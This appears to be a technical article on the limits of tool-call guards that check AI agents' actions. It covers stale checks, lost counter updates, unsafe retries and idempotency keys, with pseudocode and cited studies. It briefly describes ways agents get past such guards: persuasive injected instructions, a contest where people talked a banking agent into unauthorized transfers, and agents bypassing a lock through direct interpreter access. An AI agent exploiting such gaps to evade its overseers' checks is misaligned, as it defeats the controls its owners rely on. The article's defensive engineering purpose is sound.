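# Limits of tool-call guards for AI agents: stale checks, lost counts, unsafe retries and missing audit records

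## What a tool-call guard is and what it leaves undone

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as programs that write files or send payments, and reads their results before it takes the next step. A tool-call guard is code that runs before a tool call and allows or refuses it according to rules. Developers use guards to keep an agent inside one directory, under a spending limit or away from destructive commands.

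A guard can apply its rule correctly and still allow a write that does harm, because the rule covers only the request. The harm often depends on what happens to files, counters and outside services while the tool carries the request out. Database engineers have studied such faults for decades, but agents reintroduce them under worse conditions.

### The path of a tool call

As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, a language model only emits a structured request to use a tool, and other software does the work. That software is called the harness. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a date in notes.md. The harness sends the model the user's message, a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model returns a request that names the write tool, the path and the new text. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.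 The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool request. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents over about eight months. One user request led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls.

The guard sits between the model's request and the tool, usually in one of three places: a hook, a wrapper or a proxy.

A hook is a point where the harness pauses to run user-supplied code. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents one that runs before a tool call in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The harness sends the hook script the tool's name, its arguments and the working directory. If the script returns "deny" with a reason, the harness blocks the call and passes the reason to the model. If the script exits successfully and prints nothing, the ordinary permission rules apply. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke,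 2026) lists comparable hook points in Cursor, LangChain, CrewAI and OpenClaw.

A wrapper encloses the tool, so every call runs the guard's code first. Because the wrapper makes the real call itself, it also receives the outcome and can react to a timeout, which a hook that runs before the call cannot do.

A proxy is a separate process that requests pass through on their way to the tools, and one proxy can serve several agents. Real products mix the designs. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes an experimental guard, Prempti, in which a hook catches the call, a second program forwards it, and the rule engine of the security monitor Falco returns "allow", "deny" or "ask the user".

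When a guard refuses a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

The guard itself can fail, and systems differ in whether the call then runs by default. In Claude Code, a hook that crashes or runs past its time limit does not stop the call unless the user has changed a setting. Nor does a script that prints no valid decision and exits with code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure. Anthropic tells users to exit with code 2 to enforce a policy. In Uchibeke's specification, a call without a valid decision does not run by default.

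### An example guard

Take a guard for a tool that writes files, in pseudocode:

```
guarded_write(path, text):
    if path is not under /project/:  return "refused: outside /project/"
    n = read number from count.txt
    if n >= 100:  return "refused: limit reached"
    write n + 1 to count.txt
    result = write(path, text)
    repeats = 0
    while result is "timed out" and repeats < 3:
        result = write(path, text)
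        repeats = repeats + 1
    return result
```

This is a wrapper because it makes the write itself. The path rule resembles a default Prempti rule that monitors file access outside the session's project directory.

The counter is needed because a rule that checks one call at a time cannot enforce a total. Uchibeke concedes that the first version of the Open Agent Passport, the guard specification presented in *Before the Tool Call*, has this weakness. Many small transfers, each within the limit, can together exceed what the owner meant to allow. A long session could also reach a cap of 100 writes. In the trace that Zhu and colleagues collected, sessions had a median of 25 tool calls of all kinds but an average of 101, because a few sessions ran very long.

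The loop at the end handles slow storage by repeating a write up to three times if it times out. The only record the guard keeps is the number in count.txt.

### What a simple guard does well

A guard adds little delay. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, which checks shell commands for ten harnesses, returns within a few milliseconds for commands that its slower rules do not cover. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision on a cloud service, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds on a local machine, where starting Python took up much of the time. Both figures are small compared with the median stretch of model generation in the *TraceLab* data, which lasted 5.7 seconds.

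It is also predictable. The same request in the same state gets the same answer, so a developer can read the rules, test them and prove things about them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, to prove that any call its guard allows satisfies the written policy. The guard allows a call exactly when at least one permission applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the evaluation has raised no error. In the example guard, "under /project/" would be the permission and "count below 100" the requirement.

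The advantage that guard developers stress most is that a guard doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The model reads a prompt rule early in a session. Apache Magpie points out that the model must still follow the rule after dozens of tool calls, a compaction of the conversation and perhaps a bug report containing persuasive instructions. A guard treats a command the same way whether it came from an honest mistake or from an attacker's text.

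There is decent evidence that this matters in practice. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared agents with and without one hard rule that blocked any write made before a verification step. Without the rule, 4.3% of write calls came too early. With it, none of 467 did, and task success stayed about the same (0.490 against 0.462).

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that guards can raise task success. The study used a simulated airline desk whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including bookings and cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. With a small model, gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message. Four read-only checks before each write raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with fresh random seeds gave nearly the same gain. With a stronger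 model, gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that run and the confidence interval for the gain almost touches zero.

A guard's value depends on the condition it checks. One check, on whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, produced almost the whole gain. Another had a precision of 5%, so about nineteen in twenty of its refusals were mistaken. The checks also added little in a retail setting where the tools already enforced their own rules.

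Uchibeke reports a more dramatic result from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one. The zero is weak evidence because Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as having no permitted capabilities and a $0 limit, so any working guard would have refused everything. Uchibeke also founded the company that runs the product. The 74.6% figure is more informative because it indicates how often conversation alone got a model to request a transfer that the permissive policy then allowed.

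All this makes a fair case for keeping guards simple, at least when one user runs one agent on local files. Anthropic's development kit already runs tools that change state, such as file edits and shell commands, one at a time within a session, and only read-only tools can overlap. With no second writer, the file and the counter are unlikely to change between the check and the write. Local writes rarely time out, and if something does go wrong, the user is at the same machine and can check what happened.

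Making a guard more elaborate can cause new problems. A lock that a crashed program never released can stop all work, and a badly written check refuses good calls. Even a simple-sounding rule about shell commands becomes complicated. Apache Magpie's documentation shows that the guard has to handle quoting, nested shells, redirections and programs that launch other programs, and the developers still list cases it doesn't cover. The example guard is a reasonable design for a single user with local files. It is harder to justify once that user opens a second session, lets the agent start helpers or connects a tool that writes to a remote service.

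### Four gaps

The guarantee in *LEANGUARD* holds only if what the guard observes matches the real state and every call with consequences passes through the guard. Some actions bypass the guard. Prempti, for example, detects the command that compiles a program and the command that runs it, but not what the program then does. The usual way to limit such hidden effects is a sandbox, which restricts what a running program can reach. Anthropic also runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the results usually exist before the user's harness receives anything.

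Four further gaps remain even when the call does pass through the guard and the rule is the right one:

- The state that a check relied on can change before the write takes place.
- A counter that several processes share can miss calls made at the same time.
- A repeated write can duplicate an effect or overwrite a good file.
- After damage, the guard's records are too thin to reconstruct what happened.

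### Atomic, race condition, idempotent, tool contract

An operation is *atomic* when it happens as one step, so that no other process can act in the middle. A theater booking is atomic if the system assigns the seat and marks it sold in a single step. If a clerk instead looks at the seating plan, walks to the till and only then crosses off the seat, a colleague can sell the same seat in the meantime.

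A *race condition* is a fault that may or may not appear, depending on the order or timing of events that nobody controls. Suppose two flatmates each notice on the way to work that the milk has run out, and each plans to buy a carton later. If one brings milk home and the other sees it before going to the shop, they end up with one new carton. Otherwise they end up with two. Engineers were using the term for electrical circuits by 1954. Race conditions are hard to reproduce because adding a log or a debugger changes the timing and can make them disappear.

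An action is *idempotent* when doing it several times in a row has the same effect as doing it once. Pressing an elevator's call button again changes nothing, whereas phoning in the same pizza order again brings a second pizza. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for agents' writes. Setting a configuration value to 5 is safe to repeat because the result does not depend on the previous value. A request to create a new entry adds to the existing state, so sending it twice creates two entries.

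A *tool contract* is what a tool guarantees about repeats, read-back and delays. It is like a courier's terms of service, which settle whether booking the same parcel twice sends a second van, whether the customer can look up where the parcel is, and how late it may arrive. Many tools have no contract, or one that nobody enforces. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as idempotent (safe to repeat), but treats the mark as a hint that may be false. A tool without the mark counts as unsafe to repeat. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) finds that when an agent cannot check at once whether its request took effect, the contract determines whether a retry is safe, and better reasoning by the model does not help.

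### Why agents make old problems larger

Most of the difference comes from time. A database transaction typically finishes within milliseconds, so another process has little chance to interfere. Lyu and colleagues put the equivalent span for an agent at seconds to minutes, nearly all of it model inference. The *TraceLab* measurements are consistent with that estimate: half of all stretches of model generation took longer than 5.7 seconds, one in ten took longer than 22 seconds, and one in a hundred took longer than 1.4 minutes. Each of these times covers a single step, but an agent may read a file in one step and write to it many steps later.

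*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that the data an agent has read is not locked during inference, and that rechecking it takes significant resources. The old value also stays in the conversation. Lyu and colleagues describe how an agent that has read a setting as "off" keeps treating it as "off" until it reads the setting again or receives a message about the change.

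The example guard does not catch changes to the file's contents during this interval. It checks the path and the count moments before the write, which is an improvement on the model's minutes-old reading, but it never compares the file with the version the agent read. It will therefore pass a write based on outdated contents. The classical remedies also become less practical. Locking a file while the model generates would block every other agent that needs it, perhaps for minutes, and discarding the work after a conflict wastes all the inference that went into it.

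The other difference is that tool calls can overlap. By default, a model using Anthropic's interface may request several tool calls in one response, and the application determines their order. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* suggests running tools with side effects or shared state one at a time, but leaves that choice to the developer. Overlap within a single coding agent is modest so far. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 tool calls per step, and about one step in a hundred had more than four.

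Several agents working on the same files are a bigger source of it. Lyu and colleagues list commercial products that run teams of agents in parallel, one with up to a hundred agents on a single job. In Claude Code, the helper agents that a main agent starts trigger the same hooks as the main agent. If the example guard's path and count rules were in such a hook, several copies of the hook could run at the same time, all reading and writing one count.txt.

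## Why a passed check does not protect the write, and why a shared counter loses counts

A guard checks the system before the tool writes to it, and a change in between can make the check's correct result wrong. Security writers call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), and a shorter name is a *stale check*. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied it in Unix programs that run with special privileges. They define it as a program testing some property of an object and then acting as though the property still held, although it has changed.

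### What can change between the check and the write

Suppose the example guard handles the request to correct a date in notes.md while other processes are running:

| Time | The agent's side | What another process could do |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | The agent reads notes.md | |
| t0 to t1 | The model generates the corrected text, which takes seconds or minutes | Edit notes.md |
| t1 | The guard checks the path and the count, and allows the write | |
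| t1 to t2 | The wrapper starts the write tool, usually within milliseconds | Edit notes.md, redirect a directory, withdraw a permission |
| t2 | The tool replaces the contents of notes.md | |

By t2 the name may refer to a different file, the file may have different contents, or the permission may have lapsed. Each problem needs its own remedy.

A path can lead to a different file from one use to the next because the operating system looks it up again each time. When a program uses /project/docs/notes.md, the system starts at the root and looks up each directory in turn. If, after t1, someone replaces docs with a symbolic link (an entry that redirects to another location) pointing outside /project/, the same path leads there. Bishop and Dilger prove that anyone who can change one directory along a path can change where the whole path leads.

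A file's contents can change even when its name still refers to the same file. If a colleague adds a paragraph to notes.md after t0, the tool will overwrite it at t2 with a corrected version of the old text, and the paragraph will be lost. The 2014 HTTP standard on conditional requests, edited by Fielding, describes this problem, called a *lost update*, as one client accidentally overwriting the work of another that was acting in parallel. The old contents matter here because the agent derives its new text from them. Bishop and Dilger leave old contents out of their analysis when a program overwrites a file, since those contents are about to disappear anyway. That makes sense for their question of whether an intruder can reach a forbidden file.

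Permission to write can lapse even if the file does not change. The user may withdraw an approval, an administrator may lower a limit, or another call may use up the last of the budget. The check that passed at t1 would then fail if it were repeated at t2.

For the interval between a check and a write to cause harm, Bishop and Dilger also require that someone else be able to alter the checked object during it. They had hostile users in mind, but around an agent the other writer is more often a trusted one that does damage by accident, such as a second session or a program that reformats files on saving.

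Scanners can search code for such intervals, but not reliably. Bishop and Dilger ran a prototype scanner on the mail program sendmail and got 24 candidates, then checked them by hand and found that 5 were real. They also show that no scanner can be correct for every possible program.

### Why a second check narrows the gap but cannot close it

Checking again just before the write shortens the interval in which a change can go unnoticed, but doesn't eliminate it. However many checks are added, the last one finishes before the write begins, and a change can still happen in between.

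Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no amount of checking is enough in one well-known case. Some Unix programs run with their owner's rights, which may include reading every file on the machine. Before such a program opens a file for a user, it has to check whether the user's own rights allow it. The system call `access` checks this for a given path, and a second call, `open`, opens the path. The two calls together are not atomic, even though each one is.

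The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The program can find out whether the user has access only by way of the path, not from a file it has already opened.
- No call checks access and, in the same step, returns a fixed handle on the file.
- An attacker can win every race against the program.

Under these assumptions, nobody can write a secure version of the program. The proof treats any attempted solution as a sequence of calls, some of which check access. An attacker who wins every race can direct every check to a permitted file and every other call to the same forbidden file. All the checks pass, and because the other calls all reach the same file, the program has no inconsistency to detect. Adding more checks doesn't help, because the attacker can make those pass too. Dean and Hu add that the argument applies to any similar problem in which no single atomic operation both checks a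 resource and acquires it.

The theorem rules out a fix that is both portable and deterministic. A change to the operating system could supply the missing operation. A program can also give up its special rights before opening the file, but Dean and Hu set this aside because the calls that do this behave differently across Unix systems.

Their own proposal relies on a weaker assumption about the attacker. The program repeats the check and the opening *k* more times and confirms each time that it has opened the same file. An attacker must then win 2*k* + 1 races. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability about *p* to the power 2*k* + 1.

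To estimate *p*, Dean and Hu attacked the unprotected pair of calls on several machines. On a single-processor Linux machine, they succeeded once in 1.5 million attempts. On a two-processor machine, they succeeded 117,573 times in a million, a rate more than 100,000 times as high. So a developer who never sees the fault when testing a guard on one machine has learned little about how it will behave on another. From these rates, Dean and Hu estimated that seven extra rounds would reduce the chance of a successful attack to less than one in a quadrillion.

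They conceded that real races are not independent, but expected random delays to keep an attacker from synchronizing with the program. A year later Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, defeated the seven-round defense in 92 to 100 of 100 trials on each of three operating systems. Their attack made every race easy to win, so multiplying the probabilities no longer gave any protection. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008), in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, built a defense that withstood this attack and stronger hypothetical ones, again without changing the operating system. Repeated checking can thus be made strong, but specialists needed several years and one public failure to build a version that was.

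In an ordinary agent session, nobody is trying to exploit the gap between the check and the write, so the assumption about the attacker is too pessimistic, and one recheck just before the write will prevent most accidents. A recheck is not enough where the path rule has to hold against hostile programs on the same machine. In that case, the guard needs an operation that checks and acts in one step.

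### Putting the check into the write

Programmers have several such operations to choose from, and each covers a different kind of change.

**Acting on an opened file.** When a program opens a file, the operating system returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the file itself. Bishop and Dilger point out that another process can redirect a path but not a descriptor. A wrapper can therefore open the file, examine it, and write through the same descriptor. If the path changes in the meantime, the write still goes to the file that the wrapper examined.

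The directories along the path need similar care. The Open Group's *open, openat*, part of the standard that defines the Unix interface, describes a call that looks up a name relative to a directory the program has already opened. The lookup then starts in that same directory even if somebody renames or replaces its parents. A separate flag makes the call fail if the last part of the path is a symbolic link. The flag does not cover links earlier in the path, so a well-designed guard opens the directories one at a time and refuses links at each step.

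None of this protects the contents. Another process can open the same file and change it while the guard holds its descriptor.

**Creating a file only if it is absent.** A guard that checks for report.txt and then creates it can overwrite a report created between the two steps. The Open Group specifies a pair of flags that combine the check and the creation into one atomic step with respect to other programs using the same flags. The call fails if the name already exists, even as a symbolic link whose target does not exist. These flags protect only the creation of new files, so they don't help an agent that is correcting a date in an existing one.

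**Conditional writes.** For existing data, the write request can specify the version it is meant to replace. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* documents this for Amazon's storage service S3. Every stored object has an ETag, a string that changes with the object's contents. The client sends the expected ETag in an If-Match header, and S3 carries out the write only if the object still has that tag. Otherwise S3 returns error 412, "Precondition Failed". With another header, If-None-Match, S3 creates an object only if the name is free. When several conditional writes target the same name at once, the first to finish succeeds and the later ones fail.

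The conditional write must use the ETag from t0, when the agent read the file. Suppose the agent reads version A of notes.md and a colleague then saves version B with a new paragraph. If the guard fetches the current tag just before writing, it gets the tag for B, and S3 accepts the write because the object is still at B. The write erases the colleague's paragraph, because the check covers only the few milliseconds since the guard fetched the tag. To cover the whole interval since the read, the harness must store the tag along with the text it gave the model and send that same tag with the write. S3 then refuses the request, and the agent has to read version B and generate its correction again. This takes another model call, and if the file changes often, the write may be refused more than once.

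A conditional write works only if clients send the condition and servers honor it. The owner of an S3 bucket can set a policy that rejects any upload without the required header, whichever program sends it (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations*, 2024). It is less clear whether servers must honor the condition. The current HTTP standard requires them to evaluate If-Match, but on the HTTP working group's mailing list, Thomson (2025) agreed with a reader who thought this applied only to servers that choose to support the header. A developer can test a server by sending a wrong tag and checking whether it refuses the write.

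Support for both headers is spreading. CoreWeave (2026) has added them to ordinary uploads on its storage service. An Internet-Draft by Jurkovikj, not yet a standard, would require If-Match for changes that agents and other clients send over HTTP.

Local files are harder to protect, because the Unix interface has no call that replaces a file only if its contents are unchanged. Programs must combine a lock with a comparison instead. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that does this for Git, the version-control system. The runtime is a software layer that runs agents and carries out their actions. To change a repository, an agent must supply a token from an earlier read. The token covers the branches, the configuration and the state of the working files, among other things. The runtime takes a lock that holds across processes, compares the token with the repository again and only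 then makes the change. However, the lock only affects programs that use it. Zhang notes that an agent with separate permission to run an interpreter could call Git directly.

Agent libOS also rechecks permissions immediately before sending a request to an outside service. A one-time human approval covers a single payload and is tied to the versions of the data it came from, so the agent cannot get approval for one text and send another. Zhang accepts the small gap that remains between the last recheck and the moment the service acts, because an outside service cannot take part in the runtime's database transaction.

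A hook can use few of these remedies by itself, because the tool later opens the path itself and the hook cannot pass on the file it examined. A wrapper can hold the descriptor or send the tag.

### How a shared counter loses counts

The counter in the example guard has the same weakness, except that the other writers are copies of the guard itself. Suppose count.txt contains 97 when five calls arrive together. All five copies read 97, find it below 100 and pass. Each adds one and writes 98, although the true total is now 102. The next two calls, arriving one after the other, also pass and raise the count to 99 and then 100. The guard then starts refusing calls, after 104 writes under a cap of 100.

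Each of these decisions followed the rule. *LEANGUARD* proves that each allowed call satisfies the policy, and a proof of that kind would hold for all 104 calls, given the number the guard read each time.

The overrun can be much larger. If calls always arrived in groups of five that read the same number, the count would rise by one for every five writes, and the guard would let 500 through. The count can also go down. Suppose one copy reads 97 and then stalls while three other calls bring the file to 100, and the guard starts refusing calls. When the stalled copy resumes, it writes 98, and two more calls can pass.

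How often this happens depends on the time between reading the number and writing the new one. Call this window *w* seconds, and let other calls arrive at an average rate of *r* per second. Divide the window into *n* short slices, each with a chance of about *rw*/*n* that a call arrives. If the slices are independent, the chance that no call arrives in any of them is (1 − *rw*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*rw*) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one arrival is therefore

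1 − e^(−*rw*).

With two calls a second and a window of 50 milliseconds, *rw* is 0.1 and the chance of a collision is about 9.5%. Shortening the window to 1 millisecond lowers the chance to 0.2%, which is still about two collisions in every thousand calls. When an agent reads a tally in one step and writes the new value in the next, the window spans a model call. If that call takes 2 seconds, *rw* is 4 and the chance is about 98%.

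The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and at a steady average rate, which is reasonable for unrelated sessions that share a counter. It underestimates collisions between parallel calls from one model response, because those calls start almost together and are likely to collide even when the average rate over the day is low. It overestimates collisions when a harness runs a session's writes one at a time, because those writes cannot collide with each other.

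Replacing count.txt atomically is a common repair, but it does not prevent lost counts. The program writes the new number to a temporary file and renames that file over the old one, so a reader gets either the complete old file or the complete new one. This does keep readers from finding an empty file. Programs commonly overwrite a file by opening it in a mode that first cuts it to zero length, so anyone who reads it at that moment, or after a crash at that moment, finds it empty. A guard that treated an empty count.txt as zero would allow another 100 writes. But the rename protects only the last step of the update. In the example, five copies would each prepare a complete file containing 98 and rename it into place one after another, so four of the five counts would be lost.

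### Four ways to keep the count

Anyone repairing the guard has to choose whether it counts before or after the write. If the guard counts first and its process crashes before the write, the count is one too high and the user loses one permitted write. If it counts afterwards, a crash between the write and the count leaves the write uncounted, and a program that kept crashing at that point could go on writing without limit. A guard that enforces a cap should count first, as the example guard does.

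A lock around the whole update prevents lost counts. Each copy of the guard takes the lock, reads the number, compares it with the cap, writes the new number and releases the lock. With a cap of 100 and the count at 97, five copies take turns and read 97, 98, 99, 100 and 100, so three calls pass and two do not. The lock has to cover the read, because copies that lock only the write still lose counts. A copy can release the lock before its tool call begins because the call is already counted, and other calls then don't have to wait for a slow tool.

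The effect of a crash depends on the type of lock. The operating system releases its own file locks when a process ends, so the next copy can carry on. Some programs instead use the existence of a file as the lock. In an example from The Open Group, a program tries to create /etc/ptmp and exits if the file already exists, since someone else is presumably updating the password file. If the program that created the file crashes before deleting it, every later program exits until somebody removes the file. Removing it automatically brings back the original problem, because two programs may both check the lock and treat it as abandoned, and the slower one may then delete the new lock that the faster one has just created. With either type, a crash while the guard is rewriting count.txt can leave the file empty, so the guard needs the atomic rename as well as the lock.

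The guard can use an **atomic increment**. It sends the database one instruction, "add one if the value is below 100", and the database does the test and the addition as one step. Three of the five calls succeed and the database rejects the other two. The guard must act on the reply to that instruction. If it instead reads the value, decides, and then sends an unconditional "add one", another call can again change the value between the check and the addition.

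Storage that offers only conditional writes can do the same job with more traffic. All five copies read 97 with its ETag and try to write 98. One succeeds, and the other four read again and try to write 99. After a third round the count is 100, and the two remaining copies refuse their calls. The three successful updates take at most 12 attempts, and no copy holds a lock.

A crash after the increment leaves the count one too high but does not block other callers. If the connection fails before the reply arrives, the guard cannot determine whether the database increased the count. Retrying the increment may count the call twice, which wastes part of the allowance but does not let calls exceed the cap.

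The guard can add a line to a log for every call and use the number of lines as the count. No copy of the guard overwrites another's number, so no count is lost. According to the Linux man page *open(2)*, Linux appends by moving to the end of the file and writing there in a single atomic step. The same page warns that on NFS, a common network file system, several processes appending at once can corrupt the file, because NFS has no append operation and the client has to imitate one.

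Appending keeps the total right but does not enforce the cap by itself. If all five copies count 97 lines before any of them appends, all five calls pass and the log ends at 102 lines. The guard would still refuse the next call, whereas the counter file would have let two more through. To enforce the cap, each copy must first append a line with its own identifier and then look up that line's position. The copies on lines 98 to 100 allow their calls, and the copies on lines 101 and 102 refuse theirs.

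If a crash occurs between the append and the tool call, the log contains a line for a write that never happened. A crash during the append can leave a partial line at the end, which the guard must detect before the next entry is added to the same line. Unlike a single number, however, the surviving lines show which calls claimed a place.

**Reserving before the call and settling after it.** All the remedies so far count each call as one. Money and model tokens are harder to limit because nobody knows how much a call will use until it ends. Suppose an agent has spent $60 of a $100 budget and wants to make two calls at once, each of which may cost up to $25. A guard that only compares each call's $25 with the remaining $40 would allow both, which could bring the total to $110. If the guard sets aside $25 for the first call, only $15 is free and the second has to wait. If the first call then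 costs $12, the guard charges that amount and releases the other $13. This leaves $28 free, so the second call can go ahead.

Agent libOS works this way. Zhang distinguishes a preflight check, which rejects a call that cannot fit but sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which the runtime stores in its database. A call goes through these steps:

1. The runtime works out exactly what the call would do and makes the preflight check.
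2. In one database transaction, it confirms the permissions, reserves the maximum cost and records the action it intends to take.
3. It rechecks permissions and other changeable conditions, then sends the request to the outside service.
4. It classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.
5. It charges the measured cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

The runtime charges each cost to the agent that made the call and to all of that agent's ancestors, so a main agent cannot get around its budget by dividing the work among helpers.

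After a crash, the runtime uses the stored record to decide what to do. If there is no record of an intended action, the runtime had not yet sent anything. If a record exists and the runtime can establish that it never sent the request, it cancels the action and releases the reservation. If it may have sent the request, it treats the outcome as unknown, charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement, and does not resend the request on its own. Zhang never counts a timeout, a missing reply or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened.

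This caution leaves some of the budget unused. While a call is running, its unspent reserve can hold up other calls that would have fit, and after an unclear crash the agent's budget may be charged for work that never took place. If the developer sets the maximum too high, the guard will refuse calls with plenty of money left. A maximum that is too low removes the protection, because the outside service has already done the work by the time the runtime receives the real cost.

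Zhang's main safety tests found no unauthorized effects in 119 cases, but they mostly concern permissions and data flows, so they are weak evidence about many calls competing for one budget. The database transaction is a better reason to trust reservations, because it stops two calls from claiming the same dollar. It protects only calls that use the same database. Agent libOS lets one runtime at a time write to a given store, so two runtimes with separate stores would each keep their own total. An owner who wanted a single limit for both would need another counter that covers them together.

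## Why a retried write can repeat an effect or destroy a good file

When a write times out, the example guard retries it up to three times. Retrying is clearly right only if the write never happened. A timeout doesn't show whether it did, only that no reply reached the guard in time.

### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $40 and the call times out. The network may have dropped a message, the server may have crashed, or either may just be slow. Ding and Freedman, in *RPCs and Failure*, a Princeton lecture on distributed systems, point out that all of these can look the same to the caller. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* distinguishes five things that may have happened at the service:

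| Hidden outcome | What the service did | What sending the charge again does |
|---|---|---|
| Never ran | Nothing, because the request never arrived | Charges the customer once, as intended |
| Ran, reply lost | Charged the customer | Charges the customer twice |
| Still in flight | Nothing yet, but it will charge the customer later | Charges the customer twice in the end |
| Half done | Charged the first three customers in a batch of six | Charges those three twice |
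| Delivered twice | Charged twice, because the network delivered two copies | Adds a third charge |

After a double delivery, the caller usually receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to look for a problem.

An error reply, like no reply at all, can leave the caller unsure whether a write took effect. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers who use the company's payment service to treat a reply with code 500 (a server error) as an unknown outcome, because the operation may have had effects before it failed. Invalid parameters and rate limits, by contrast, stop a request before it runs, so the caller can safely send it again once the problem is fixed. A guard therefore needs at least three categories of result: success, failure and unknown.

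AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes that it is fairly simple to perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by sending requests until one is confirmed. Performing it exactly once is harder. The example guard guarantees none of these. It gives up after four attempts, so the write may never happen, or all four attempts may take effect. The guard counts the four attempts as one write, so if every call took effect and then timed out, a cap of 100 writes would let 400 through.

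Removing the retry loop from the guard would not stop all retries, because other software also repeats requests. According to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*, its C++ storage library by default retries any operation that fails with a retryable error for up to 15 minutes, even if the operation is never idempotent. AWS documents a development kit for long workflows that reruns an interrupted step by default. After a "timed out" message, the model may also request the same write in a new tool call, which the guard treats as a new action.

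### Why checking before a retry is not enough

Before retrying, a careful agent lists the recent charges and sends the request again only if the $40 charge is missing. This works when the charge went through and only the reply was lost, provided the service lists new charges immediately. It fails with a *late commit*, a request that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting. The agent finds no charge and sends a second request, and then the original goes through as well.

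*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that no cleverer way of checking can solve this. The proof concerns a write that is unsafe to repeat, sent to a service that offers no way to label repeats. It uses these symbols:

- *t*₀ is the time at which the request times out.
- *δ* is the further time that passes before a late request takes effect.
- *λ* is the lag before a new effect shows up when the caller reads the service's records. It is zero if effects show up at once.
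- *π* is the caller's recovery policy, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from what the caller has observed so far.
- *T* is the time, counted from *t*₀, within which *π* always completes the task if the original request never runs.

The claim is that whenever *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, the policy is certain to produce a duplicate.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the original request never runs. The only way to complete the task is to send the request again, so *π* resends it no later than *t*₀ + *T*. In the second, the original request takes effect at *t*₀ + *δ*. Until *t*₀ + *δ* + *λ*, every read returns the same result in both worlds, because the effect either hasn't happened or isn't visible yet. The caller therefore has the same information in both worlds when *π* resends the request, so *π* resends it in both. In the second world, both requests take effect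 and the customer pays twice.

Suppose new charges show up in the records after one minute and the policy always finishes within ten. If the original request takes effect 12 minutes after the timeout, the customer is charged twice. A policy that takes an hour fails in the same way if the delay is long enough. The stated condition is stricter than necessary, because the argument holds whenever the delay plus the time a charge takes to show up exceeds the policy's time limit (*δ* + *λ* > *T*). A delay of just over nine minutes can therefore defeat some ten-minute policies. Slow records make the problem worse because a charge that has already gone through may not be visible when the caller checks.

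There are two solutions, and each has a drawback. The caller can stop and ask a person who has access to better information, but then it no longer completes the task by itself. Or the service can promise that no request takes effect more than some time *Δ* after the timeout. The caller must then wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ* and read the records once. If the charge is missing, the original request can no longer take effect and the caller can safely send another.

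The caller has to wait *Δ* + *λ* for every unclear write, and *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* notes that few services document such a limit. A caller can guess one, but if some requests are delayed for hours, a short guess will miss them. Waiting only for the lag *λ* doesn't solve the problem either, because the lag starts when the charge takes effect, and the caller doesn't know when that is.

### Why a reused key is enough

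An *idempotency key* is a label that the caller sends with a request so that the service carries out that request at most once. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that keys solve the problem if the service meets three conditions:

- It executes each key at most once.
- It answers a repeat with the outcome of the original request.
- If a batch stops halfway, a repeat with the same key continues from where it stopped.

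The caller then keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgment. This produces exactly one effect in all five outcomes in the table, so the caller never has to work out which one occurred. The effect can't happen twice, because the original, the retries and any copies made by the network all carry the same key, and it can't be missed, because the caller doesn't stop until the service confirms it. If the original arrives an hour after a successful retry, the service finds the key in its records and does nothing.

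A write is guaranteed to take effect at least once only if the guard keeps retrying until the write is confirmed. If the example guard used idempotency keys and kept its limit of three repeats, it would never charge anyone twice, but it could stop before confirming whether the charge went through.

The service must look up each incoming key in a table. If the key is new, the service carries out the request and stores the reply. If the request has already finished, it returns the stored reply, and if the request is still running, it makes the caller wait. Lee, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, built such a mechanism for a storage system and found that it added less than 4% to write time. They stress that the service must store the effect and the record of the request in one atomic step. Otherwise, a server that charges a card and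 crashes before storing the key will charge the card again on the next attempt.

That atomic step is impossible for some effects. Ding and Freedman give the example of a cash machine that crashes just before or just after it dispenses $100. Logging and dispensing are separate actions, so after a restart the log cannot show whether the customer got the money. A service that relies on other services has a similar difficulty, so AWS recommends passing the key on to every downstream service.

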